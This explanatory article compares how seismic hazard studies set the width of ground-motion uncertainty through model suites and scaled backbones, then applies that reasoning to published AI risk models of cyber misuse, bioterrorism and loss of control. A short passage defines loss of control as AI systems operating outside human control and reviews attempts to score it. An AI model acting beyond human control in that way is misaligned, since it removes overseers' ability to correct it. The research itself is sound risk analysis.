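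The suite's σμ was generally above 0.2. It fell below that value within 10 km of the earthquake at periods longer than 1 second, and in a small range of magnitudes and distances around magnitude 4.5 and 8 km at periods near 0.5 seconds. At short periods, the suite and the backbone had about the same spread. At periods of 1 second or more, the suite generally had more spread than most of the other trees in the comparison and roughly matched NGA-East.

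In a tree for Wylfa, another British nuclear site, σμ was much higher, between 0.5 and 1.0 at long periods for the earthquakes likely to control the hazard. With a σμ of 0.75 and a hazard-curve slope of 3, the mean design shaking would be 2.3 times the median. Three of the tree's seven models were variants of one British simulation model, and Aldama-Bustos and colleagues think unrealistic long-period predictions from two of these variants probably caused the high σμ. A suite can therefore be too wide for reasons unrelated to what analysts know about the site.

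### From ground motion to the hazard curve

A narrow band matters only if the earthquakes it applies to contribute much to the hazard. The Sizewell team checked this by applying Toro's formula in reverse to the finished hazard curves. The implied σμ was lowest at periods around 0.2 seconds, where it was still above 0.2. At periods longer than 1 second, it was about 0.3 or higher, despite the narrow band close to the earthquake. No single combination of magnitude and distance dominates the hazard at Sizewell, so wider bands elsewhere made up for the narrow ones.

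The check is lenient because uncertainty about the earthquake sources could keep the implied σμ above 0.2 even if the ground-motion branches alone gave a lower value.

Differences between branches in predicted shaking can also cancel when the hazard curve is calculated. Suppose two earthquakes, one near and one far, contribute equally to the rate of exceeding some level of shaking, and the hazard curve has a slope of 3. One branch raises the near earthquake's shaking by 0.3 in natural logarithms and lowers the far one's by 0.3. The other branch does the reverse. Each branch multiplies one contribution by 2.46 and the other by 0.41, so both give a total rate 1.43 times the central value. The two hazard curves therefore coincide at this level of shaking, even though σμ is 0.3 for both earthquakes.

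If the branches instead raised or lowered both earthquakes together, as in a scaled backbone, the rates would be 2.46 and 0.41 times the central value. The mean would still be 1.43, because it depends only on the spread for each earthquake, but the fractiles would be much further apart. Two trees with identical maps of σμ can therefore give different 84th percentiles, which British nuclear studies must report.

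A backbone model's errors are probably only partly correlated from one earthquake to another. It may underpredict shaking from a nearby magnitude 5 earthquake but not from a distant magnitude 7 one. In *The Ground-Motion Characterization Model for the 2022 New Zealand National Seismic Hazard*, Bradley, Bora and colleagues (2024) reduced the spread of their two backbone models for this reason.

This correction makes the mean design shaking too low. If σμ should be 0.4 for each of many contributing earthquakes and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty in the whole hazard curve is equivalent to a σμ of about 0.28. Branches with a spread of 0.28 give fractiles about the right distance apart, but they put the mean design shaking only 13% above the central branch. The full spread of 0.4 for each earthquake would put it 27% above.

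### Objections to backbones

Multiplying every prediction by the same factor implies that analysts are as uncertain about a magnitude 5 earthquake at 40 km as about a magnitude 7.5 earthquake at 5 km. Aldama-Bustos and colleagues found that this uncertainty (σμ) did not change with magnitude in the 2020 European backbone they plotted, and hardly changed with distance in their own backbone. They note that physics-based simulations suggest it should vary with both magnitude and distance.

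Several trees, including those for Sizewell, Wylfa and Thyspunt, have less spread at periods of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds than at other periods, as do the NGA-West2 models, but the two trees built on a single equation do not. Perhaps good recordings are more plentiful for those conditions, or shaking at those periods is less sensitive to regional differences. If so, a uniformly scaled backbone overstates the uncertainty there. With a hazard-curve slope of 3, using a σμ of 0.4 where 0.2 was right would make the mean design shaking about 20% too high.

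The trees that show this pattern are not independent, however. The Thyspunt tree started from two of the 2008 NGA models, and the Sizewell suite includes a later version of one of them. Models may converge at the same periods because they are related. Analysts also do not have to scale a backbone uniformly. Canada's 2015 offsets varied with distance, and the stress branches in the Idaho tree spread apart or converge depending on magnitude and period. Aldama-Bustos and colleagues direct the criticism at particular trees, not at backbones in general.

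Both approaches set a width for the uncertainty, although having to choose one is another complaint about backbone models. Choosing a suite of published models sets the width less openly. At Wylfa, it led to a σμ of up to 1.0, which nobody there would have picked deliberately.

The objection that one equation hides alternatives to its own structure is harder to answer. New Zealand's modellers commissioned two backbones, which differed in how shaking depends on magnitude, distance and period. Atkinson (2022) sought to balance recordings and simulations in *Backbone ground-motion models for crustal, interface and slab earthquakes in New Zealand*, which provides a central model with upper and lower alternatives. Stafford developed the other backbone. Scaling either one up or down would not reproduce the shape of the other. An analyst can use two or three backbones, as the Thyspunt team did,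 but must then decide how much weight to give each, which again raises the question of what a weight on a model means.

Backbones also leave out the uncertainty in any property that the analyst does not vary. In the Sizewell backbone, for example, the stress parameter and kappa mainly affect short periods, so the spread of the branches shrinks as the period grows, even though long-period shaking is no better known than short-period shaking. The suite had more spread at long periods because its models differ in many other ways. Analysts can add branches for the missing uncertainty, as the Idaho team did for long-period shaking, but they must first notice that it is missing, whereas a diverse suite may include it by chance.

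### What recent studies chose

In 2022, Boore and colleagues published a case against using suites for single sites, and the Sizewell team published a defence of its own suite. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Boore and colleagues object to choosing and weighting models by how applicable they seem to a region, while the Sizewell team adjusted all five of its models to the local rock and tested the resulting spread in several ways. The team also compared its logic tree with those for Wylfa, which used a suite, and Thyspunt, which used adjusted and scaled backbones. It treated both as examples of what the British regulator calls relevant good practice.

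Boore and colleagues' caveat about broad regions applies to their own procedure, which needs local estimates of stress parameter and attenuation. Scaling a backbone needs less local information and has worked over areas as large as Canada and Europe. National models have nonetheless moved to backbones slowly.

| Hazard model | Tree for shallow earthquakes | Main source of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2020 | One backbone outside the Baltic shield | Differences between recorded regions |
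| New Zealand, 2022 | Two backbones and five published models | Upper and lower branches of each model, and differences between models |
| United States (48 adjoining states), 2023 | Suites of models | Differences between models, with added higher and lower copies in the west |
| Puerto Rico and US Virgin Islands, 2025 | Scaled backbones | Branches that allow for magnitude and distance |

New Zealand's previous national model, from 2010, used a single ground-motion model from 2006, so its ground-motion tree had no spread. For shallow earthquakes, the 2022 version gives about two-thirds of the weight to two backbone models. Five conventional models share the rest equally, each with a weight of about 0.07. Experts decided the split between the two groups.

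Bradley and colleagues give practical reasons for this compromise. Apart from Canada's 2015 model, analysts had used backbones almost entirely for single sites. The New Zealand team did not want to change its methods too much in one revision, because engineers who use building codes value stable results. It also lacked time to explore how the new backbones affected the hazard or to work out how to choose between them. The team expects later versions to give backbones more, or all, of the weight.

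The team used the US formula to add higher and lower copies of the conventional models. It chose this formula over Al Atik and Youngs' statistical error, which is smaller, because New Zealand has few recordings of moderate and large earthquakes. The tree has three branches for each of seven shallow-earthquake models and twelve branches for each of the two kinds of subduction earthquake, which gives 21 × 12 × 12 = 3,024 combinations.

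Bora, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Hazard Sensitivities Associated with Ground-Motion Characterization Modeling*, replaced the single model with the new tree, kept the earthquake sources the same, and found that the mean hazard rose across the whole country. In Wellington and Te Anau, where the hazard is high, the old model's result at return periods of 475 and 2,475 years lay near or below the 10th percentile of the new range. In Auckland and Christchurch, it lay within the range. An engineer in Wellington who relied on the 2010 curve had no indication that the estimate might change so much. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the added spread, because the new models also have different medians and scatter.

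The USGS kept suites in its 2023 model for the 48 contiguous states. Stewart and colleagues advised it to keep its existing western branches. They also considered a proposal to give the scatter σ its own logic tree instead of attaching each model's σ to its median, but they judged this unnecessary for the 2023 version and suggested it for research. *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values* (Altekruse, Powers and Milner, 2026) lists the revisions that the USGS released in August 2026, and none of them replaces the suites with a backbone.

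The USGS made both changes in its 2025 model for Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, which has separate trees for σ and is its first national model with scaled backbones for the median, according to *2025 USGS National Seismic Hazard Model for Puerto Rico* (Shumway, Milner and colleagues, 2026). *Ground-motion characterization for the 2025 U.S. National Seismic Hazard Model* (Moschetti, Aagaard and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of models from NGA-West2 and its counterpart for subduction zones, together with local recordings. The previous model for the islands dated from 2003, so the USGS had less recent practice to preserve there than on the mainland.

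*The 2025 Puerto Rico and Virgin Islands U.S. National Seismic Hazard Model* (Withers, Moschetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic tree that accounts for variations in magnitude and distance, which partly answers the objection to uniform scaling. The newer ground-motion models generally predict less shaking than those of 2003, but greater scatter and epistemic uncertainty raised the hazard. Withers and colleagues put the resulting changes at up to 10 to 20% for shaking with a 2% chance of exceedance in 50 years. The steering committee that reviewed the model found it suitable for building codes at return periods of 475 years or longer.

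### Checking the width against recordings

Boore and colleagues note that there is, by definition, no direct way to quantify the correct range of epistemic uncertainty. An analyst who knew how far the central model was from the truth would correct the model.

Recordings can still show that particular models are wrong by more than a logic tree allows. New Zealand's modellers compared the candidate models with a selection from 32,349 recordings of 5,067 earthquakes. For earthquakes on the boundary between the two plates, each model's average error was typically within 0.5 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 1.65. For earthquakes inside the sinking plate, two models had average errors close to 1.0, or a factor of 2.7, over a wide range of periods.

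Errors of 0.5 to 1.0 are large compared with a σμ of 0.2 to 0.4. But New Zealand has few recordings from earthquakes above magnitude 6 within 50 km, so the comparison mostly tests how well the models predict shaking from smaller or more distant earthquakes. The team used the results to exclude some models but not to set weights. Of the two models with the largest errors, the team dropped the old one and kept the new one with close to a quarter of the weight.

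The comparisons also showed that several models left out the extra energy that seismic waves lose behind New Zealand's volcanic arc, where they pass through hot rock. The developers of the recent subduction models had mostly restricted their data to sites in front of the arc, and nearly all the New Zealand recordings used for Atkinson's backbone came from such sites. The modellers therefore had to adjust every subduction model in the tree, both conventional and backbone, which lowered the calculated peak acceleration hazard in the north-west of the North Island by 20 to 30%.

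Adding models or widening the scaling factor would not have revealed this effect. A wide enough backbone might have included the right level of shaking behind the arc, but it would also have allowed the same error in front of it. Bradley and colleagues say they made this adjustment and one other after trial calculations gave hazard estimates they considered unrealistically high. Theory and recordings supported both changes, but analysts who look for errors only when the hazard seems too high will tend to miss errors that make it too low.

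Where instrumental records are scarce, historical reports of felt shaking and damage may help. Britain has many such reports, covering magnitudes and distances that matter for design, up to about magnitude 5.5. Aldama-Bustos and colleagues suggest comparing logic trees with these reports in future, but they expect qualitative conclusions at best because converting descriptions of damage into accelerations is so uncertain.

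### What one earthquake can show

In November 2019, a magnitude 4.9 earthquake near Le Teil, in the Rhône valley in southern France, broke the ground surface, which is rare at that magnitude. Strong earthquakes are uncommon there and nuclear plants are nearby, so it is worth checking how well a hazard model's ground-motion tree would have predicted the shaking.

One earthquake is weak evidence about how wide a tree should be. Suppose many instruments record an earthquake and the average shaking is twice the central prediction, a difference of 0.7 in natural logarithms. Shaking in the region may generally be stronger than the central prediction, or this earthquake may have been unusually energetic for the region. If the average strength of shaking varies between earthquakes with a standard deviation of 0.35, a tree with a σμ of 0.40 implies that such differences have a standard deviation of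 √(0.40² + 0.35²) = 0.53, and a tree with a σμ of 0.15 implies 0.38. The observed difference is therefore 1.3 standard deviations for the wide tree and 1.8 for the narrow one, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the wide tree.

More instruments would not help, because they would all record the same earthquake, which may be unusual. If the wide tree were correct, one earthquake from each of ten regions would typically favour it by only about 4 to 1. Further earthquakes in one region would show where that region's median lies, but not how much medians differ between regions.

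The Le Teil rupture was also extremely shallow, at a depth of about a kilometre, so a misfit could reflect how models treat depth instead of anything specific to southern France. A single earthquake can be decisive if its shaking lies far outside every branch or reveals an effect that the tree leaves out, but a moderate misfit is consistent with either a good tree or a poor one.

### Models fitted to each location

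Part of the difficulty comes from using one equation for many places. Most ground-motion models treat the differences between sites as random scatter, as if any one site could shake like any of the others in the next earthquake. Seismologists call this the ergodic assumption. A non-ergodic model instead estimates how each location differs from the average, sometimes including the effects of particular sources and paths.

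Bradley and colleagues split the variance of the recordings in a way that shows what this can achieve:

σ² = τ² + φ_S2S² + φ_SS²

Here τ is the variation between earthquakes, φ_S2S is the variation between sites, and φ_SS is the remaining variation. With invented values of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, σ is 0.70. An analyst who knew exactly how a site differs from the average could remove φ_S2S, which would lower σ to 0.57.

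An analyst who does not know this must put the missing 0.40 into the logic tree. If the effects of individual earthquakes are known, one recording at the site lowers this uncertainty from 0.40 to 0.30, ten lower it to 0.13, and fifty to 0.06. The choice between a suite and a backbone matters less at a site with recordings, because they correct much of any error in the starting model there.

At a site with no instrument, the whole 0.40 remains as epistemic uncertainty. The mean hazard is then about the same as under the ergodic assumption, but the fractiles are further apart. New Zealand's modellers built their database, which covers 359 instrument locations, partly so that later studies could fit such models. Most of the recordings are of weak shaking. They can show how a site amplifies small motions, but softer soils respond differently to strong shaking, and modellers still have to estimate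 the shaking from a nearby magnitude 7 earthquake using a model developed largely with data from elsewhere.

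## Whether published AI risk models have the same flaw

Several groups have published AI risk models, which turn explicit assumptions about AI capability, use and safeguards into a probability or size of harm. Analysts could estimate the uncertainty in that harm by collecting these models, weighting them and measuring their spread, as hazard analysts did with ground-motion models. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts to recommend a similar approach, in which several models of a risk are kept and their results compared. They cite climate science and epidemiology as precedents, and argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence in the estimate.

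Ground-motion models can agree because they share data and methods. AI risk models may agree for the same reason, depending on how researchers built them. This parallel is an inference from published descriptions of both kinds of model, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

The most detailed set of models comes from SaferAI, a research organisation, and its collaborators. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from amateur invoice fraud to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

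H = N × A × P × D

The expected loss in dollars per year is H = N × A × P × D, where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. With invented values, 100 attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause an expected loss of $20 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attackers and their chance of success, the expected loss would be $80 million a year.

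An attack has several steps, such as entering a network and then moving between its computers. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so

P = Π P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ is success at step i and B is the AI's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

The modellers first estimated each quantity for a world without useful AI, using law-enforcement reports, security companies' statistics and press coverage. One expert reviewed each of these baselines. The next step was to estimate how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. For the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts (of 43 invited) gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. Each expert had to give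 50 estimates for that model alone, all with a range and a rationale.

This was too slow and expensive to repeat for the other eight risk models, so the team prompted one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

The team fitted a probability distribution to each expert's best guess and range for each quantity, then combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each of the simulation's many runs picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The resulting distribution of yearly loss reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

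In seven of the nine models, the expected loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware model for small businesses, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such differences multiply, so halving each of N, A and D reduces the loss to one-eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher, in places by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the humans did.

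In the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers gained AI. This was partly because the simulated experts predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had.

Narrower ranges reduce the mean for the same reason that too little spread reduces the mean seismic hazard. A lognormal quantity with a median of 1 has a mean of 1.65 if the standard deviation of its logarithm is 1.0, and 1.13 if it is 0.5. Halving the spread of all four quantities in this way would cut the expected loss by 78% without changing any median.

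### Biological misuse, loss of control and timelines

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies six quantities, including the number of people with relevant training, the share who would try to make a virus in a given year, and the number of deaths if an epidemic began. Righetti set the values using case studies, interviews, data from a forecasting survey, and comparisons with rare events in other fields.

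The model gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI help. The figure would rise to 14,000, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000, if AI taught many more science graduates the laboratory skills and helped with planning, and nobody added safeguards. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and gave their own values. Their central estimate for the same scenario was 8,000.

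For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues instead asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for probabilities. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities.

A third approach is meant to automate the estimates. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) divided an AI's written instructions into steps and estimated each step's chance of success from the most similar items in a reference set. They multiplied these chances together and then by the average number of casualties in past attacks.

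Quantitative models are less developed for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for several risk factors into one score, which had a correlation of 0.57 with failures in simulated scenarios. This score measures how close a system is to conditions in which control could be lost, so it cannot be averaged with a yearly probability. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that some researchers think standard probabilistic methods do not suit the problem.

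| Source | Outcome | Main source of estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Yearly economic loss from nine kinds of cyberattack | Nine experts for one model, one language model for eight | Higher with AI in seven of nine |
| Righetti | Expected yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers | One author, using several kinds of evidence | 2,000, rising to 14,000 |
| Williams and colleagues | Yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 46 experts | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% |
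| Kim and Potluri | Expected casualties per attempted attack | Reference set of test items, records of past attacks | 0.58 for anthrax, 18.94 for sarin |
| *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* | Score for closeness to loss of control | Observed behaviour of AI systems | Coefficient of 0.57 with simulated failures |

Timeline models estimate when AI will reach some level of capability, and a risk model could use that estimate as an input. The AI Futures Project built one for *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports two medians for when AI will fully automate coding, 2029 from Kokotajlo and the early 2030s from Lifland.

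### Which inputs the models share

The nine cyber models share nearly all their inputs. Every estimate of AI's effect depends on either Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition tasks, or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues used these benchmarks even for phishing, although neither tests the ability to deceive people. All nine models also use the same four-part equation and catalogue of tactics, and eight use estimates from the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its Cybench score also defined the current level of AI capability, so the team was using it to estimate how useful a system like itself would be to attackers.

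One rule for choosing the scenarios was that AI should be expected to make a noticeable difference in them. This was a sensible use of limited time, but averaging the nine results would probably overstate AI's effect on cyberattacks in general.

The five NGA-West2 models are alternatives to one another, but the nine cyber models cover different attacks, such as phishing and espionage. The spread across the nine mostly reflects differences between the attacks, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty about any one of them. Errors that the models share matter when someone adds up the losses. Suppose the nine losses are equal and each has a standard error of 50%. The total then has a standard error of 17% if the errors are independent and 45% if they have a correlation of 0.8.

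The two estimates of epidemic risk are not fully independent. Righetti is an author of both and, in the report on the six-part model, thanks at least four of the survey's other authors. The eleven reviewers were not independent of the model either, because they had its report and estimated the same six quantities.

The traceable links between biology and cybersecurity are weaker. John Halstead and Matthew van der Merwe commented on or edited both Righetti's report and the cyber paper. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the cyber team's method in full, cites Righetti. But the two projects rely on different capability tests and estimate different harms. Having the same reviewers does not show that two estimates share an error, since a reviewer may have removed errors from both.

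Forecasters' estimates can still converge when they see one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey linked to a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices with laboratory work. After respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably. Some of this narrowing was justified, because the trial was new evidence. But because respondents had seen both, it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from the trial and how much from following the group.

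### A common structure

Most of these models multiply uncertain quantities, and Jackson and colleagues note that modellers usually treat them as independent. That is rarely realistic, because an AI good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that published estimates tend to overlook such dependencies. The cyber models allow for some of them by drawing all the values in each run from the same expert and by linking the steps to benchmark scores.

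Ignoring a positive correlation makes the final range too narrow, even if the range for each quantity is right. Suppose a model multiplies four lognormal quantities whose logarithms each have a standard deviation of 0.5. If they are independent, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 1.0, and the mean is 1.65 times the median. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the mean is 3.5 times the median. But estimating the correlations is hard. Five quantities have ten pairs and ten have 45, so experts would soon have to answer more questions about correlations than about the quantities.

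Kim and Potluri report that deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities change their final score by only about 1%. Their derivation assumes that these deviations average out to zero across the steps. If a method instead made every probability in a ten-step plan 10% too low, the product would be 65% too low.

A common structure can also make models agree about what to do. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with very different estimates of harm are still useful if they rank interventions in the same order. But in any model that simply multiplies its inputs, halving one input halves the harm, whatever the other values are. Two such models will therefore both rank a measure that halves the number of attackers above one that cuts their success rate by a third. This agreement is evidence about the world only if the modellers estimated the effects of the two measures separately.

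### Errors outside the ranges

An expert's range for a quantity in a model expresses doubt about that quantity but not about the model itself. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond to it, both of which make the estimated loss too high. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the estimate too low. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that many current models may give only a lower bound, because they cover a small part of the possible scenarios. Nobody knows the net effect of these omissions.

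Data are scarcest for the worst outcomes, as they are for large earthquakes near a site. In the cyber project, only the language model estimated AI's effect on espionage by leading states and on attacks on power networks. In the ransomware results, the human experts' distributions developed heavier tails as the assumed AI became more capable, reflecting greater doubt about capabilities that nobody had yet seen. The simulated experts' distributions showed no such pattern, so the other eight models may have too little spread where they extrapolate furthest.

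Estimates for biological and chemical attacks depend heavily on a few events. Kim and Potluri's figure of 2,315 casualties per sarin attack is an average over five attacks, so one more attack could change it greatly. There is no past case of an epidemic started by one person, so Righetti turned to comparisons from other fields.

### Estimates that differ enormously

Other evidence suggests that AI risk estimates are far apart rather than too close together. In Kim and Potluri's study, the automated method gave one set of anthrax instructions a 1.2% chance of success, while two annotators with doctoral-level training put it at 16.5%. For sarin the two methods nearly agreed, at 0.8% and 0.5%. The simulated and human experts in the ransomware model also gave very different estimates, although they used the same equation and benchmarks.

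Individual models can also have very wide ranges. If Righetti's range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths comes from a roughly lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 1.7, whereas most seismic site studies imply a σμ between 0.3 and 0.6. The central estimates alone, 14,000 from Righetti and 8,000 from the reviewers, have a spread of just 0.28, which greatly understates the uncertainty in the models.

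People disagree more fundamentally outside the modelling papers. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs were incompatible. The two sides disagreed about what AI will be able to do and what would cause what, but seldom about current facts. People with such different views would presumably build models with different structures, so a suite that represented both sides should not be too narrow. But podcast guests do not usually put their arguments into equations, and people who consider a risk far-fetched have little reason to spend months modelling it. The published models may therefore omit one side of the debate.

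Even when published estimates disagree widely, the true value may lie outside their range, and similar estimates may measure different things. The yearly baseline risk of an epidemic is 0.15% in Righetti's model and 0.3% in the expert survey. The first figure covers only lone attackers, while the second covers human-caused epidemics in general, with a threshold of 100,000 deaths, so their closeness is weak evidence for either. Combining dollars lost, deaths, yearly probabilities and abstract scores in one logic tree would make even less sense, because σμ is meaningful only if every branch predicts the same quantity.

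Recordings eventually show which ground-motion models predict too much or too little shaking. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk models have no such test for catastrophes, because the events have not happened. They mention Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by how well they have predicted, but that method needs a record of predictions and outcomes. Experts do not agree even roughly on how likely loss of control is, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

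### Forecasts that were mostly too slow

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, because their outcomes arrive within months or years. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI capabilities, revenue and economic effects, but not risk models, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

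| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
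| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

These errors share at least one likely cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a value about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also overlooked that, on the usual curve of progress, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who all reasoned this way would be wrong in the same direction, and the differences between their forecasts would not reveal the shared error.

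The errors went in both directions, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by early 2026, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on a software-engineering test by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. In another survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's one large miss was on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks used in the cyber models, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

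On many measures, the actual pace of progress fell within the range covered by *AI 2027* and the superforecasters together. Forecasts from only the superforecasters and the public would have missed several outcomes in the same direction. The difference between these two sets of forecasts resembles the difference between the whole ground-motion literature and the few models included in a logic tree.

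Faster progress than expected does not necessarily bring more harm than expected. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. The cyber and biological models also estimate risk for a given level of capability, so a capability forecast that is too slow puts the wrong date on those estimates but does not make them wrong. Anyone using the models to estimate the risk in 2027 would also need a capability forecast, and its error would carry over into the result.

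### What an AI backbone would look like

A backbone model for AI risk would be a single causal model whose branches scale its inputs up and down. Some of this work has already been done. The cyber models use one equation for every scenario, and Righetti has published an online calculator that lets readers enter their own values. Scaled branches would also help experts pinpoint where they disagree, which is one of Murray and colleagues' stated aims.

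Past forecast errors could help to set the branches. For each old forecast, an analyst would calculate the logarithm of the outcome divided by the prediction. The analyst would then use the average of these logarithms to shift the centre and their standard deviation to space the branches. Suppose past forecasts of a quantity were too low by an average factor of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. With Miller and Rice's three points, the branches would be 0.63, 1.5 and 3.6 times the new forecast, weighted one-sixth, two-thirds and one-sixth. Their weighted mean would be 1.7 times the new forecast.

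The forecasting record is not yet good enough to set this width. Todd's examples come from one 18-month period in which a single acceleration affected most of the measures. Counting the examples as independent would repeat the mistake of treating many recordings of one earthquake as many earthquakes. The examples also concern test scores and revenue, so using them to set the width for deaths or economic losses would require assuming that forecasters are about as wrong about harm as about capability, and no evidence supports that.

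Seismic backbones also start from a well-recorded host region. Cybercrime is the closest equivalent in AI risk, but its records are poor. Attackers seldom reveal their failures and victims often hide breaches, so even the probability that an attack succeeds without AI is uncertain. Jackson and colleagues add that databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. As criminals start using AI routinely, it will also become harder to tell what attacks would have looked like without it.

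Even with a good host, an analyst would need a theory for adjusting the model to new conditions. For earthquakes, the source formula shows how changing the stress parameter affects high-frequency shaking. No theory predicts how the number of successful attacks changes when an AI's benchmark score doubles, so the cyber team had to ask its estimators. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks. Murray and colleagues had told the language model that this AI could also solve all the easier ones, so the estimate should not have fallen.

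Language models may become better at this. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened, among the remaining challenges. The cyber models depend entirely on conditional questions.

Experiments could provide something like local recordings. A trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory directly measures one input to a model of biological risk, but not the others, such as how many people would attempt an attack. If six inputs contributed equally to the variance of the logarithm of the result, measuring one perfectly would reduce the standard deviation of that logarithm by only 9%.

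A backbone would also hold the model's structure constant. Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative to the SaferAI approach, a network of causes that includes defenders' measures and estimates whether a threat crosses a set threshold. Scaling N, A, P and D would not reproduce that network. An analyst could use both approaches, as New Zealand's modellers used two ground-motion backbones.

### Lessons from climate models

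Climate scientists have tried both approaches. Research centres run the same experiments with their own climate models, and other scientists treat the results as an ensemble, much like a suite of published models. Scientists also run a single climate model many times with different values for uncertain parameters, such as how fast ice falls through clouds. This second method resembles a backbone model, although no source cited for AI risk makes that comparison.

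Climate modelling centres borrow code and ideas from one another, so their models share errors. For example, most models over several generations have produced too much rain south of the equator in the tropical Pacific. Scientists had to compare the models with observations to find this error, because most of the models shared it.

Changing the parameters of one climate model can give a much wider range of results than comparing models from different centres. In 2005, Stainforth and others reported that versions of a single model warmed by from less than 2°C to more than 11°C when carbon dioxide doubled. The main models from different centres at the time ranged from about 2°C to 4.5°C. The wider range was not necessarily more accurate, and later evidence has made its upper end look very unlikely.

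Varying a single model's parameters does not always produce enough spread either. In 2012, Yokohata and others compared two collections of models and four single-model ensembles with climate observations. The spread of the collections was broadly wide enough and tended to be slightly too wide. Some of the single-model ensembles were too narrow for variables such as sea-level air pressure. Yokohata and others could not tell whether the underlying model or the choice of parameters caused the narrow spread.

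That result is evidence against a general rule that suites are too narrow and that a backbone fixes the problem. It also depended on decades of worldwide measurements, whereas AI risk modellers have patchy incident reports for common cyberattacks and nothing comparable for an AI-assisted epidemic or a loss of control.
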